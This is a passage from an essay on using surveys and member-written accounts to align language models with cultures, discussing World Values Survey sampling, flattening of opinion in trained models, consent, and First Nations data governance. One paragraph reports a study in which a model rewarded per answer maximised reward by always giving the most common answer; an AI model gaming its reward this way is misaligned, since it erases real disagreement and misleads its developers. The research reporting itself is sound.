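The problem comes from choosing the country as the thing to match, not from using the Jensen-Shannon distance. That measure does have a known weakness. It ignores the order of the options, so it penalises confusing "strongly agree" with "agree" as much as confusing it with "strongly disagree". Many later studies instead use the Wasserstein distance, which counts how far the shares would have to move along the scale. But if the three options here run in order, one minus the normalised Wasserstein distance still gives a much higher score for the country (0.98) than for the people (0.45).

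### What happens when developers train on the answers

Researchers have since started training models on the survey as well as measuring them with it. In *Aligned but Flattened*, Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026) trained six open models with 4 to 9 billion parameters on WVS answers from 14 countries, including New Zealand and Australia. They then prompted each model to answer as survey respondents, giving each person's country, region, sex, age, social class, education and marital status. The match with real answers improved for every model, by 1.7 to 11.9 points out of 100.

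But training reduced diversity, which Zhang and colleagues define as how differently a model answers for people from different countries. Real respondents score 37.9 on this measure, while the models scored between 17.5 and 31.2 before training and below 11 afterwards. Humans used an average of 3.6 different options per question, and the trained models used between 1.1 and 1.7. When asked how far they trust people of another nationality, 53.8% of the humans chose "trust somewhat", yet nearly all the trained models answered "do not trust very much" every time. That option is next to several popular answers, so a model that always picks it is rarely wrong by much.

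If a developer rewards a model for correctly guessing what each person said, the safest guess is the most common answer. Ziaei (2026), in *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, calculated that always giving the most common answer in each country would be right 63.2% of the time. None of the 16 models in that study did as well.

The best of them, a 70-billion-parameter open model trained on WVS answers, was right 57.9% of the time on questions it hadn't trained on. Its answers varied half as much as people's did, measured by standard deviation. The figure was 70% to 87% for the United States, Britain, Germany, the Netherlands and Australia, but 16% for Ethiopia and 11% for Nigeria, where the model gave nearly the same answers for 660 people with different opinions.

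Survey training was only part of the cause. Before any post-training, the underlying model's answers varied slightly more than people's do, and equally so in Western and other countries. The first round of general instruction training removed half of that spread and opened the gap between the two groups. Ziaei also tried rewarding a smaller model for each answer in proportion to how many people gave it, but this made the problem worse because the model could maximize its reward by always giving the most common answer. Another attempted fix, having an untuned model answer 5% of the questions, raised Nigeria's retained spread from 13% to 36% on a held-out part of the test.

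*Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (Czolgowski and Iyasele, 2026) compared three models with the answers of 63 demographic groups in the United States, Slovakia and China to a single World Values Survey question, "How important is God in your life?", answered on a scale from 1 to 10. Training the Polish model Bielik on data from its five worst-matched groups reduced the mismatch by 16.8%, but the worst-matched groups were then elderly Chinese instead of elderly Americans.

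A developer can also leave the model alone and change the prompt. Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, put 101 questions to four commercial and open models in several ways. With GPT-5.4, the average distance from the human answers was about 0.34 on a scale from 0 to 1 when the prompt gave no country. It barely changed when the prompt mentioned the user's country. It fell to 0.31 when the model had to answer as a person from that country, and to 0.27 when it had to predict how such a person would answer. Prediction also came closest for two of the other models, but the framing made almost no difference for Claude Sonnet 4.6. For cases like the Havasupai chatbot discussed earlier, this suggests that a model that writes "they believe" will often be more accurate than one that writes "we believe". The reason for asking permission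 before using a people's voice doesn't depend on this result, but a developer loses little accuracy by avoiding that voice.

Survey answers are a reasonable standard for what a model reports about a group but a poor one for what it recommends, and a single match score doesn't separate the two. One of Ziaei's test questions was whether a man can be justified in beating his wife, on a scale from 1 (never) to 10. The best model answered 1 for all 1,544 respondents in 11 countries, although the average answer in Kenya was 3.44. Hardly anyone would want a chatbot to base its advice to Kenyan husbands on the survey. But a chatbot that describes Kenyans as unanimous is wrong about them and conceals a problem Kenyan women may want people to see.

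### Who writes the questions and who answers them

An international board develops the World Values Survey's common questionnaire, and a research institute in each country translates it. A country takes part when a principal investigator there raises money locally and runs the fieldwork under the overall supervision of the survey's Executive Committee, according to the survey's *Funding Partners*. Even the U.S. survey needs a sponsor, and the University of Michigan's *U.S. participation in the 8th wave of the World Values Survey* is a request for money to interview 2,500 American adults.

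Researchers in each country do much of the survey's work, so it would be unfair to describe it as Westerners questioning everyone else. Indigenous peoples are in a weaker position because membership is usually by country. But the World Values Survey's *WVS 2010-2012 Wave, revised master* (2012), the questionnaire for the sixth wave, has separate codes for Andalusia, Galicia and Northern Ireland. A people with a research team and a budget could presumably have its own sample too, but it would still be answering the common questionnaire.

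The sampling rules make it easy for a national survey to miss a small people concentrated in one region, as many Indigenous peoples are. The World Values Survey team in Indonesia states that a sample must cover at least 95% of the population, and that a team may leave out regions with less than 1% to 3% of it for practical reasons. The team's own sample for the current wave has 2,306 respondents from 18 provinces, none of them in Papua, where Indigenous peoples speak hundreds of languages. In the previous wave, the South Korean survey skipped Jeju Island because under 1% of the country lives there, according to the World Values Survey Association's *World Values Survey Wave 7 in South Korea*.

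Even when a national survey includes members of a minority people, their number is small. The usual minimum is about 1,200 interviews per country, which would include about 36 members of a people that makes up 3% of the population. If 70% of those 36 chose a particular answer, the margin of error would be around 15 percentage points either way. Only about one in every 200 random samples of 2,500 Americans would include a Havasupai person.

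New Zealand should be a much easier case, because Māori make up roughly 17% of the population. A sample of 1,200 adults that mirrored the country would include an estimated somewhat fewer than 200 Māori, since the Māori population is younger than average. In the Indonesian team's account of the rules, a sample should reflect gender, age, urban or rural residence, education and income, but ethnicity isn't listed. Even 200 people would be spread over dozens of iwi, the Māori tribes or nations, so researchers could learn something about Māori in general but almost nothing about a particular iwi.

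The samples shrink further when AI researchers use only part of the survey data. Zhang and colleagues tested their models against 80 respondents per country, which for New Zealand would mean perhaps a dozen Māori. Their prompts didn't mention ethnicity, so a model would get the same prompt for a Māori woman and a Pākehā (European New Zealander) woman of the same region, age, class, education and marital status. Czolgowski and Iyasele dropped nine of their 72 planned groups because fewer than ten people in each had answered. Poland wasn't in the latest completed wave, so they used Slovakia in its place without asking any Poles. They give sensible reasons, such as a shared Catholic heritage and similar histories since 1989.

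### Whether the categories fit

A second complaint is about the survey questions, and better samples would not resolve it. Cross-cultural psychologists speak of an *imposed etic* when researchers apply one culture's category to another as if it were universal. One example is the question "How important is God in your life?" The average answer in China is 2.8, and 52% of respondents choose 1, "not at all important". Czolgowski and Iyasele describe China as "strongly secular" on this basis. But someone who tends the graves of ancestors every spring and consults a temple before a wedding could truthfully answer 1, as could a lifelong atheist, and a model trained on that answer would learn to treat them alike.

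*Culture is Everywhere* (Oh, Cha and colleagues, 2025) argues that such assumptions run through the evaluation of language models generally. For instance, developers have tended to test for fairness using Western categories such as race and skin tone, which leaves harms based on other categories unmeasured. Answer scales are also a problem. The paper cites research in which Chinese and Japanese raters preferred the middle of a scale while Americans readily gave high scores. A model tuned to match those answers could learn a habit in how people use rating scales and present it as moderation in their views.

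Adapting the survey for language models can make the problem worse. *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (2026) turns WVS questions into dilemmas with two possible responses, one for each end of a dimension, and then alters the model's internal states to shift its choices. The goal is to move the model around the Inglehart–Welzel map, which places whole societies on two axes: traditional versus secular-rational values, and survival versus self-expression. A people that regards its obligations to ancestors as rational might reject the first axis, but neither the dilemma nor the map allows that answer. Wedgwood and colleagues left out questions about local neighbourhoods and communities because they make no sense when put to a language model. This was reasonable for their purpose, but it removed some of the questions closest to how people live.

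I don't think this criticism defeats every survey question, and the survey's translators aim for wording that keeps the same concept in each language. Most people can understand and answer a question about whether they trust strangers or think men make better executives. The criticism is strongest where an answer depends on a concept the respondents wouldn't use themselves, and only people who know the culture can identify those questions.

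Branco, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Progressing beyond Art Masterpieces or Touristic Clichés*, go further, arguing that comparing models with survey statistics misses culture altogether. They define a culture as what a group takes to be its own, which sets the group apart and binds its members together. Survey studies sort answers by class, education, age and sex, but much of what a group shares cuts across those divisions. Their example is fado, the Portuguese song tradition, which people in Portugal love whatever their schooling. On this view, a model could match Portugal's answers on every WVS question and still capture nothing of what the Portuguese take to be their own.

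Branco and colleagues are right that an opinion many members hold need not be part of their culture. Most Portuguese people presumably have a view on immigration and jobs, but few would mention it if asked what being Portuguese means. But their argument supports a weaker conclusion than the one they draw. Duties to parents or to the dead are values that surveys can ask about, and many peoples would consider them central to their culture. Those duties are still cultural even if old and young members disagree about them. Their alternative also has its own sampling problem, because the annotators who decided what counts as Portuguese culture were nine undergraduates aged 19 to 25.

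In *Too Much Alignment; Not Enough Culture*, Orlowski, Norhashim and Koh (2025) object that fixed categories strip away context. They cite the anthropologist Clifford Geertz's example of a twitch and a wink, which are the same movement of the eyelid but mean different things. They propose using ethnographic methods, involving social scientists and gathering feedback from users of different backgrounds. This would probably produce better descriptions, but it wouldn't by itself give a people any more authority, because an ethnographer can be as much of an outsider as a pollster. Projects such as Re3Culture, which start from members' own words, come closer to self-definition.

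### The case for random sampling

Despite these faults, a random sample can reach members of a community whom consultation usually misses. A developer that consults a people will probably meet its council, its best-known artists and whoever has time for meetings. It is much less likely to meet a teenager who has left the church, a woman who is afraid of her husband or a man who thinks the council is corrupt. They are members too, and the argument from respect applies to them as much as to their leaders. The survey's rules call for samples that represent all adults in private households, whatever their nationality, citizenship or language, according to IHSN, an international catalogue of household surveys. Respondents also answer in confidence, so they can contradict the official account without anyone in the village finding out.

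The benefit depends on how strictly the interviewers follow the method. Under earlier rules recorded by IHSN, countries with full random samples weren't allowed to replace a person who was out or unwilling with someone easier to reach. Other countries used quotas, which are cheaper but include more people who happen to be at home and willing to talk.

Outsiders can also check claims based on surveys. Ziaei needed the answers of real Nigerians to show that a model had erased most of the disagreement among them. If a developer says its model reflects what elders told it in a private meeting, outsiders have nothing to compare the model against. A shared questionnaire can also cover dozens of countries at once, whereas a developer that negotiated with each people separately would reach very few, most likely those with lawyers.

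Surveys can be good evidence of a people's values, but 1,200 people who each describe their own values haven't authorised a company to speak for their nation, just as an accurate election poll doesn't elect anyone. A random sample may be most useful as a check on whoever does claim that authority. If a council approves a description of its people and two-thirds of a random sample reject it, the developer has a reason to go back and ask again.

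### The five questions, and what sampling could mend

Some of the failures are due to sampling. A survey team could interview more members of a small people, and about 320 interviews would bring the margin of error on that 70% answer down to 5 points. The team could also include remote regions, record which people each respondent belongs to, and interview in more languages. Developers could then report a separate score for each people, which would reveal the 0.42 in the worked example. For a people as small as the Havasupai, the team would have to approach nearly every adult, and could hardly do so without dealing with the tribe.

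Interviewers using the 2012 questionnaire told respondents that their answers would be confidential and would contribute to a better understanding of what people believe and want. Testing whether a chatbot misdescribes Nigerians arguably fits that purpose, but training one to answer as a Nigerian is much further from what respondents agreed to. Interviewing more people on the same terms would only increase the number who had not consented to that use.

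| Question | The survey as a target for AI | Could better sampling mend it? |
|---|---|---|
| Who defines the group? | The survey counts a country's residents, and developers treat the country as the culture | Partly. A people could have its own sample, but someone must still decide who belongs |
| Who chose the questions and categories? | An international board wrote them, and developers picked a subset | No |
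| Who agreed to each use? | Individuals agreed to an interview about their values; no people agreed to AI training | No |
| Who controls the data? | The survey organisation publishes them, and anyone may download them | No |
| Who can correct or withdraw the result? | Any researcher can recheck the figures, but a people can't recall them or the models trained on them | Only in part. A larger sample would give a people better evidence of an error |

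The flattening that Ziaei and Zhang and colleagues found arises in training, so it is not in the table. Even with a perfect sample of Nigerians, a developer would have a model that gives one Nigerian answer, unless the developer changed what training rewards.

A people can write its own questions, interview a random sample of its members and keep the answers, so random sampling doesn't require outside control. First Nations in Canada run a health survey in broadly this way.

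## Letting members describe their culture while developers decide

Instead of using a pollster's questionnaire, a developer can ask people to describe themselves and treat what they write as the standard for its model. University researchers, Google and Microsoft have each tried this. Their studies come closer to self-definition than the World Values Survey does, because members supply at least some of the words. But the researchers still decided what to ask, how to sort the answers and what to use them for.

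### Models that sound like outsiders

A company that wants to know what blind people think about immigration could interview some or tell a chatbot to answer as a blind person. In *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) tested whether the chatbot's answers sound more like members of a group or more like outsiders imagining them. They recruited 3,200 people in the United States through an online platform and paid them $12 an hour. For each of 16 identities, including Black women, Baby Boomers, non-binary people and people with impaired vision, 100 members answered for themselves and 100 outsiders answered as they thought a member would.

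Four models from 2023 then answered the same questions, after being told to speak from the perspective of someone with that identity. One question was what it is like to be such a person in American society today, and others were about politics or whether a message was offensive. The researchers turned each answer into a list of numbers, so that answers with similar meanings lay close together. For every model answer, they found the nearest answer by a member and the nearest by an outsider, and tested which was closer on average. They repeated this with five other measures of similarity, for a total of 24 comparisons per question across the four models.

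The models' answers about life in America were significantly closer to the outsiders' answers in 18 of 24 comparisons for people with impaired vision, 16 for non-binary people and 23 for White people. On the two political questions, the counts were 27, 32 and 15 out of 48, in the same order. When asked about immigration as a person with impaired vision, GPT-4's answer mentioned "not being able to fully see the images of crowds at the border". The effect disappeared when the task was to judge whether a message was offensive, because identity hardly changed anyone's answer.

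Wang and colleagues suggest that the training data is the cause. Online text seldom records who wrote it, so a model learns what "a blind person" is like from passages that contain those words, many of them written by sighted people. White Americans rarely mention their own race, which would explain why models portray them from the outside too. Prompting with a name such as Darnell Pierre instead of the label "Black man" usually moved the answers closer to what Black participants wrote, but this method can't work for blindness because no name marks a writer as blind. If this explanation is right, a people of 650 should fare worse than any group in the study, since outsiders have written nearly everything online that mentions it, though nobody has tested this prediction in their case.

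The models' answers also varied less than people's. Across 100 answers, GPT-4 tended to use only three of the five points on a rating scale. The models often described non-binary life as a uniform struggle to have one's pronouns respected, whereas one participant explained that they were transmasculine and used both "he" and "they". Raising the randomness setting didn't help much, because GPT-4 started to produce gibberish before its answers became as varied as people's.

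There are two reasons to be careful with the comparison between members and outsiders. In many cases the two sets of human answers didn't differ significantly from each other, so a model's being closer to one of them may mean little. Some participants also seem to have had a chatbot write their answers. One of the researchers read through several sets and judged that this was likely for 6 of the 100 outsiders who wrote as non-binary people but only 2 of the 100 non-binary participants. Because models tend to write alike, these answers make the outsiders look more similar to the model, though there are probably too few of them to explain the whole result.

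Wang and colleagues connect the finding to Alcoff's worry about speaking for others. In their example of autism, informed and often well-meaning relatives and carers may press for medical treatment, while autistic people would prefer accommodations and less stigma. The researchers also separate whether models *can* replace human participants from whether they *should*, and hold that the second question would remain even if engineers fixed every technical fault. Their experiment bears only on the first question.

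### What sorting does to an answer

MacMurray van Liemt, Davani and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural Authenticity*, give members more freedom at the start. The Google team used an existing survey that had asked people to describe, in their own words, the artefacts, practices or other attributes they considered most important in their culture. It used the answers from Brazil, France, Germany, India, Indonesia, Italy, Japan, Mexico and South Korea. The survey had also covered Cameroon and Nigeria, but the study uses no African answers. *Cultural Authenticity* says the open question reflects "representational agency", a community's power to define its own identity.

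They then compared people's answers with what models say:

1. Gemini 2.5 Flash sorted the survey answers into eleven categories, such as cuisine, architecture and religious rituals. A country's profile is the share of labels in each category.
2. For each country, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku each answered 85 differently worded prompts five times.
3. Gemini 2.5 Pro marked which categories came up in each response, which gave every model a profile of the country.
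4. The team subtracted the country's profile from the model's to find the errors.

GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku matched people's priorities less well in countries culturally further from the United States, while Gemini showed no such trend. The three models' errors were almost identical, with correlations between 0.968 and 0.977. MacMurray van Liemt and colleagues conclude that the models share a tourist's view of culture, and that switching between them would hardly help.

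A country's profile depends heavily on how the software labels people's answers. One Japanese respondent listed shrines, temples, the Buddhist festival of Obon, visits to graves, the equinox observance of Higan and the first shrine visit of the New Year. The software labelled this answer as architecture, events, customs and values, but not as religious ritual. In the finished profile of Japan, architecture has 55.6% of the labels and religious rituals have 2.8%. When an Indian respondent named the Ram temple in Ayodhya and Krishna's birthplace in Mathura, two of the holiest places in Hinduism, the software labelled the answer only as architecture.

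The team checked 258 of the labelled answers, using Google Translate for languages none of them read well, and reported 97% precision. Precision is the share of applied labels that are correct, so missing labels don't lower it. The Japanese answer could get a perfect score, since shrines are buildings and Obon is an event.

Only the Japanese respondent could have said whether the software chose the right label. It may have, since plenty of Japanese people visit a shrine at New Year without thinking of themselves as religious, and "custom" may be the word they would choose. The instructions for sorting the *models'* responses also define religious rituals to include worship and rites around death. A model that mentioned grave visits at Obon could therefore get the religious label that the Japanese respondent's answer didn't, and the comparison would make the model appear to exaggerate religion.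 The paper does list religious rituals among the "exotic" topics that models favour.

The counting method causes another problem. The published instructions tell the software to choose one category for a person's answer (though some of the published examples have several) and to list every category in a model's response. Each category counts once per response, so a long response that touches on all eleven gives each of them 9%, even if most of the text describes shrines. Only about a fifth of the prompts asked about culture in particular, and many asked for everything the model knew about the country, so it isn't surprising that the answers read like an encyclopedia.

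This also makes the correlation above 0.97 less impressive than it looks. Suppose that two models have nearly even profiles and otherwise nothing in common, with each category straying from an even split by a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. Across the eleven categories, the average human shares have a variance of about 145 squared points, mainly because architecture is so large. Both models' errors contain those same human shares, so the expected correlation between them is

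$$\frac{145}{145 + 2^2} \approx 0.97$$

The models may well share a tourist's view, but two unrelated models with even profiles would have scored about the same.

Nobody can compare thousands of answers in many languages without sorting them into something simpler, but it matters who decides what to leave out. Showing respondents the labels given to their answers and asking whether anything was missing would have taken each of them about a minute, and it would have given them a say in how their words were interpreted.

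### Personal values and perceived community values

The Microsoft study keeps more of what people meant. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (Yao, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) describes Re3Culture, a dataset built with more than 700 people from China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. Participants filled in two standard values questionnaires and wrote principles about how people in their culture should behave. They then picked practical questions and, for each one, ranked the relevant values, wrote an answer and listed inappropriate responses. They did this twice, once for themselves and once for what they believed their community expects.

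One finding is that data from another culture can't replace data from the target culture. For example, a random subset of the Japanese sample gives a better estimate of Japanese values than the full sample from another country. This matters to a developer that wants to recruit participants in Seoul for a product it will sell in Tokyo.

However, Yao and colleagues found that values differed nearly as much within a culture as between cultures. On a questionnaire with six-point answers, average scores on ten basic values typically differed by 0.306 between demographic groups in the same culture and by 0.354 between cultures. Some of the gap within cultures may be noise, because averages for small groups are unreliable, and the four Asian societies studied may differ less from one another than they would from Nigeria or Brazil. Even so, a developer that surveys only young people in Japanese cities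 could misjudge Japanese values by almost as much as one that surveys Koreans.

The questionnaires were also poor guides to particular decisions. The researchers took pairs of values that a participant had ranked for a practical question, and checked whether the same person's questionnaire ranked them in the same order. The orders matched about 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. People's priorities depend on the subject. Conformity outweighed self-direction in questions about law and social justice, and the order reversed in questions about personal life choices. The true figure may be somewhat higher than 53%, because GPT-5.4 matched each value that participants chose to one of the questionnaire's ten, and its mistakes would move the result towards 50%.

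People can also give similar answers for different reasons. Two Singaporeans thought that neighbours shouldn't press people to set their air-conditioning to 25°C in a heatwave. One prioritised educating people with facts and using resources responsibly, while the other prioritised people's freedom to choose how they live. In a dataset that kept only their answers, they would appear to agree completely.

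The most useful distinction in Re3Culture is between *personal values*, which participants hold, and *perceived community values*, which they think their culture expects. The two were similar but not identical. Imagine a town where most women privately think it is acceptable for a wife to refuse to nurse her father-in-law, but each assumes her neighbours would condemn it. A chatbot that reports personal values will tell a worried daughter-in-law that most people would understand, while one that reports perceived community values will warn her to expect blame. Both answers are accurate, and she would probably want both.

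If the chatbot has to present either personal or perceived values as "the culture", somebody must choose which. Personal values reflect what members actually think, but adding them up doesn't produce a shared norm. Perceived values are closer to a norm, but they can preserve a stereotype or an expectation that most people have privately abandoned. Yao and colleagues advise choosing according to the intended target of the training, which in practice leaves the decision to the developer. On the argument from respect, members should decide what counts as their culture.

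When the researchers told recent models, including GPT-5.4, to answer as members of each culture, the answers already matched perceived community values more closely than personal ones in nearly every case. They also matched adults under 45 better than older people, and in Singapore they matched the Chinese, Indian and Malay communities better than smaller groups such as Eurasians. The models' answers still varied less than people's did, so the flattening that Wang and colleagues found in 2023 persists.

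One of the project's rules may account for some of the difference between the two sets of written answers. If more than 80% of a participant's paired answers were very similar, reviewers treated this as a failure. The rule presumably caught people who copied one answer into both boxes, but it would also have caught anyone who sincerely agreed with the community about nearly everything. The two perspectives also differed in the questionnaires, where the rule didn't apply.

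### Who chose the questions first

Participants in Re3Culture picked the questions they answered, and rejected any that they didn't consider important, distinctive of their culture and realistic. But they chose from a list that GPT-5.2 had already filtered. It first removed questions that it classified as not depending on values, then searched the web to assess whether each situation was realistic. In a trial of the first step on 100 questions that people had labelled, it wrongly discarded 12 of the 55 that should have stayed.

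Next, several models answered the remaining questions while playing members of different cultures. A question was kept only if the answers differed enough between those cultures. Finally, a model checked that each remaining question involved values recognised by established academic theories.

The role-playing step is hard to reconcile with the study's results, which show that models are inadequate substitutes for members. If real Koreans and real Singaporeans would answer a question differently but the models playing them answered it the same way, no participant saw it. The filter also favours whatever sets a culture apart. Someone who thinks that kindness to children is central to Korean life may find no question about it because other cultures value it too.

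For each question, participants saw a short list of values drawn from 396 that the researchers had extracted from models' answers. They could add their own, which is a safeguard, but most people filling in a long form will probably choose from the list. Some lists also included two values that the software had classified as irrelevant, to catch inattentive participants. Anyone who chose one had to check their submission again, even a member who saw a connection that the software had not detected.

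Human reviewers then checked the answers. They couldn't rewrite an answer, and they had to accept an unusual view if an identifiable group held it. But they could return an answer if they judged its account of the community to be stereotypical or "a very small minority viewpoint". This protects the dataset from careless answers, but it also lets reviewers, rather than participants, decide which dissenting views are too rare to include.

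Yao and colleagues prepared the questions in advance because inventing them from scratch would have meant more work for participants and more uneven quality. Members had a good deal of freedom within this set of questions but no part in preparing it. Yao and colleagues could have kept most of the practical benefit while letting a panel of members see a sample of the rejected questions and restore some.

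| Question | Wang and colleagues | MacMurray van Liemt and colleagues | Yao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who defines the group? | Researchers chose identities that a recruitment platform could supply | Researchers used countries | Researchers screened people by nationality, language, family background and the culture they identify with |
| Who chose the questions and categories? | Researchers | Researchers asked one open question and set eleven categories | Software filtered the questions; members chose among the rest and could add values |
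| Who agreed to each use? | Individuals took part in a paid study | Individuals answered a survey | Individuals did paid work through local firms |
| Who controls the data? | The researchers, who withhold participants' answers under the terms of consent | The research team | The research team |
| Who can correct or withdraw the result? | The paper gives the groups no procedure | The research team checked the labels; the paper gives respondents no such role | Participants revised their own answers when reviewers asked; the paper gives the communities no procedure |

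### Whether paid participation is respectful enough

Members' own accounts are good evidence of whether a portrayal is accurate. They can expose an imitation that outsiders would find convincing, and they show how much people in one culture disagree. But a model that matched these accounts perfectly on every measure in the three studies would get the same scores whether the group had welcomed it, never heard of it, or asked the developer not to build it. None of the studies compared a version that members controlled with one that developers controlled. Such a comparison would only show whether members' control improves a portrayal, not whether developers owe them that control.

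A developer can reply that paid, informed participation is already respectful. The participants are adults who chose to describe their lives for money, and if they understood the purpose and the pay was fair, it's not obvious who has a complaint. A blind woman who wants to explain what her life is like doesn't need permission from an association for the blind, and requiring it would be disrespectful to her. Participants may also support the purpose of the research. In Microsoft's survey of users in the four countries, more than 80% said it was at least "somewhat necessary" to align language models with their culture, although three of the four possible answers were degrees of "necessary".

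This reply is convincing for most of the groups in these studies. Millennials and White men have no organization that could give or refuse permission for them. Japan and China have governments, but few people would feel more respected if a ministry had to approve what a chatbot says about their culture. For groups like these, the reasonable demands are better information, fair pay and a chance to correct mistakes. It's hard to judge whether Microsoft's participants were paid fairly, because the paper doesn't say how much they received. The project cost between $15 and $28.50 per participant-hour, depending on the country, but that includes the recruiting firms' services.

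The "informed" condition is also hard to meet. Re3Culture is meant to support future work on cultural alignment, and a person who answers a question about caring for parents can't know which products will later use the answer. Wang and colleagues avoided part of this problem by keeping their participants' answers private. That protects individuals but also prevents a group from examining the answers used to describe it.

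The reply is weakest for a people with its own government. Suppose the Havasupai Tribal Council refuses to let a company build a chatbot that says "we" on the tribe's behalf. The company builds it anyway, using descriptions of the tribe's values from 40 Havasupai whom it paid generously and told exactly what it would do with their answers. The company may have treated each of the 40 with respect, but it has overruled the one body that can answer for the tribe. Any of the 40 could still publish their own views under their own name, and the company could quote them with their consent.

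## A health survey governed by First Nations

A people that objects to outsiders surveying its members can run its own survey. First Nations, the Indigenous peoples of Canada other than the Inuit and the Métis, have run the First Nations Regional Health Survey since 1997. It uses random samples and confidence intervals, much like the surveys that AI developers download, but First Nations organisations decide what to ask and who may see the answers.

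In 1994 the Canadian government launched three large surveys to track the nation's health over time, but left out First Nations people living on reserves and in northern communities. Yet the biggest gap in official data was on reserves, according to *Pathways to First Nations’ data and information sovereignty* (2016). When the government later planned a supplementary survey to fill the gap, First Nations representatives from across the country formed a steering committee and took over the project and its resources. In 1996 a committee of the Assembly of First Nations, the national organisation of chiefs, called for a survey every four years. The 1997 pilot included Inuit, who then left to pursue their own surveys.

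The steering committee eventually became the First Nations Information Governance Centre (FNIGC), a non-profit with a mandate from the chiefs and a board drawn from the regions.

### Why possession joined the other three

At a brainstorming session in 1998, the steering committee came up with "OCA", for ownership, control and access. The name echoed the Oka Crisis, a 1990 standoff over Mohawk land in Quebec. The committee soon added possession to make OCAP, the forerunner of CARE.

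*Ownership* means that a community owns information about itself collectively, as a person owns personal information. *Control* extends from the first idea for a study to the destruction of the files. *Access* means that a First Nation must be able to see data about itself, wherever the data are held, and that it decides who else may see them. *Possession* is physical custody of the data.

Possession matters because a contract alone can't secure ownership, control and access, according to a legal review by Krista Yao that Schnarch (2005) describes in *Ownership, Control, Access, and Possession (OCAP) or Self-Determination Applied to Research*. Canada's Access to Information Act lets people request records that the federal government holds, and a written agreement about who owns the statistics doesn't prevent their release. The Act protects personal information, but a table about a named community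 contains none. It also protects information that other governments share in confidence, but in 2014 it recognised only a handful of First Nations as governments, according to FNIGC's *Ownership, Control, Access and Possession (OCAP™)* (2014).

FNIGC gives the example of Health Canada, the federal health department, which in 2001 began passing records of First Nations people's prescriptions to Brogan Inc., a consulting firm that offered them for sale to drug companies. The department had removed details that identified individuals but not those that identified their communities. It told the Assembly of First Nations only in 2007, after agreeing to extend the arrangement for five more years. It defended itself partly by saying that Brogan could have obtained the data under the Act anyway. FNIGC now tries to give the federal government only figures that FNIGC would accept being made public.

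A First Nation can have possession of its data without running its own servers, which many can't afford. It needs a custodian that has to follow its instructions and that no law can force to hand the data to someone else. Five Mi'kmaq First Nations in Nova Scotia hired outside organisations to build a health registry. Their agreement lets any of the five end its participation and have its data removed, and provincial law recognises First Nations as governments.

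### One round, from questions to files

Data collection for the fourth round was still under way in the year to March 2025, so the national figures here come from the third, whose interviews ran from March 2015 to December 2016. According to its *National Report of the First Nations Regional Health Survey Phase 3* (2018), FNIGC revised the previous questionnaire with regional committees, data analysts, the Assembly of First Nations and Health Canada, which funded the survey. They weighed each question's usefulness against the time it took to answer, and considered whether it fitted the survey's cultural framework and allowed comparison with earlier rounds. Many regions added their own questions. An outside ethics committee asked for changes before approving the study in August 2014.

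The survey team started its sampling with the federal Indian Registry, which counted about 467,800 people in 630 communities. They included every community of more than 1,500 people and a random selection of those with 75 to 1,500. Within each community, they selected people from the band's membership list by age and sex. In the fourth round, interviewing could begin only where community leaders had agreed, according to *Regional Health Survey Phase 4*, a fact sheet from the First Nations Health Authority in British Columbia.

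Regional organisations trained community members to interview their neighbours, usually at home with a laptop. In Quebec, 62 local interviewers did most of the interviewing, and a travelling team went wherever they had fallen behind. These details come from *Methodology*, by the First Nations of Quebec and Labrador Health and Social Services Commission.

The third round reached 23,764 people in 253 communities. After removing incomplete questionnaires, FNIGC had answers about 6,062 children, 4,968 teenagers and 12,137 adults. It keeps the national database, while ten regional partners keep their own. FNIGC decides who may use the national data, the regional organisation decides for regional data, and each First Nation decides for data on its own community. FNIGC chose the national report's writers by competition, including some from outside First Nations. Each chapter went through technical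 reviews and a separate cultural review.

The questionnaire has a topic called "balance", covering a person's physical, mental, emotional and spiritual state, which is the clearest sign of who designed it. The topic reflects a framework by Jim Dumont, a traditional teacher, who defined health as "the total health of the total person within the total environment". On this view, losing a language or a connection to the land is itself a loss of health, even if it never leads to a diagnosis. A survey built around diseases and visits to the doctor would not record that loss.

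Official surveys have moved closer to this view. In Statistics Canada's *Health care access and experiences among Indigenous people, 2024*, 86% of First Nations people living off reserve thought it important to have health services that support traditional medicines and healing. But that question is about tradition as something health services should support, whereas in Dumont's framework tradition is part of being healthy.

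### How well it measures

Although First Nations govern the survey, many of its common questions came from other national surveys, including the Canadian Community Health Survey, so that First Nations could compare themselves with everyone else. According to FNHA's *Regional Health Survey Four*, these comparisons helped when COVID-19 vaccines were scarce, because advocates could show that chronic disease, overcrowded housing and poor access to care affected First Nations people in British Columbia more than the general population. The province then included First Nations adults, wherever they lived, among the first to receive the vaccine.

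The large sample also makes the survey's estimates more precise. The survey found that 51.6% of the population it covers was under 30, with a margin of error of about one percentage point either way, compared with about 15 for the small group in the earlier example. In Quebec, the minimum sample was too small to give reliable results for any one small community, though a community could pay for extra interviews. In British Columbia, FNHA collected answers from nearly 6,000 people in 122 communities during the third round.

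FNIGC reports a response rate of 78.1%, or 76.1% after removing incomplete questionnaires. But FNIGC's *New report provides unprecedented look at trends over time in the health* describes the first figure as a share of the *target* number of surveys, which may make participation look higher than it was. If a team wants 100 interviews, approaches 150 people and interviews 78, its response rate by this method is 78%, but only 52% of the people it approached took part. FNHA says that in the fourth round it keeps drawing names until its groups have even numbers, so the two rates could differ in practice. The reported rate also can't show whether the communities that agree to take part differ from those that refuse.

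I'm unsure whether local interviewers make the answers better or worse. People may trust a neighbour more than a stranger from Ottawa, but a woman whose husband hits her may not want to tell an interviewer who is his cousin. The Quebec commission warns that people may give socially acceptable answers to sensitive questions. Teenagers in Quebec filled in their own questionnaires, which should help.

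The survey is also slow and financially dependent on the federal government. FNIGC's revenue comes mainly from federal contracts for national surveys, according to its 2024–25 annual report, *Coming Together*. The government that left First Nations out in 1994 could therefore delay the next round without touching the data. The chiefs wanted a survey every four years, but the main rounds began in 2002, 2008 and 2015. Quebec had planned the fourth for 2021, but its interviews, the first in the country, didn't start until the winter of 2022–23, according to FNIGC's *RHS Phase 4 debuts in Quebec*.

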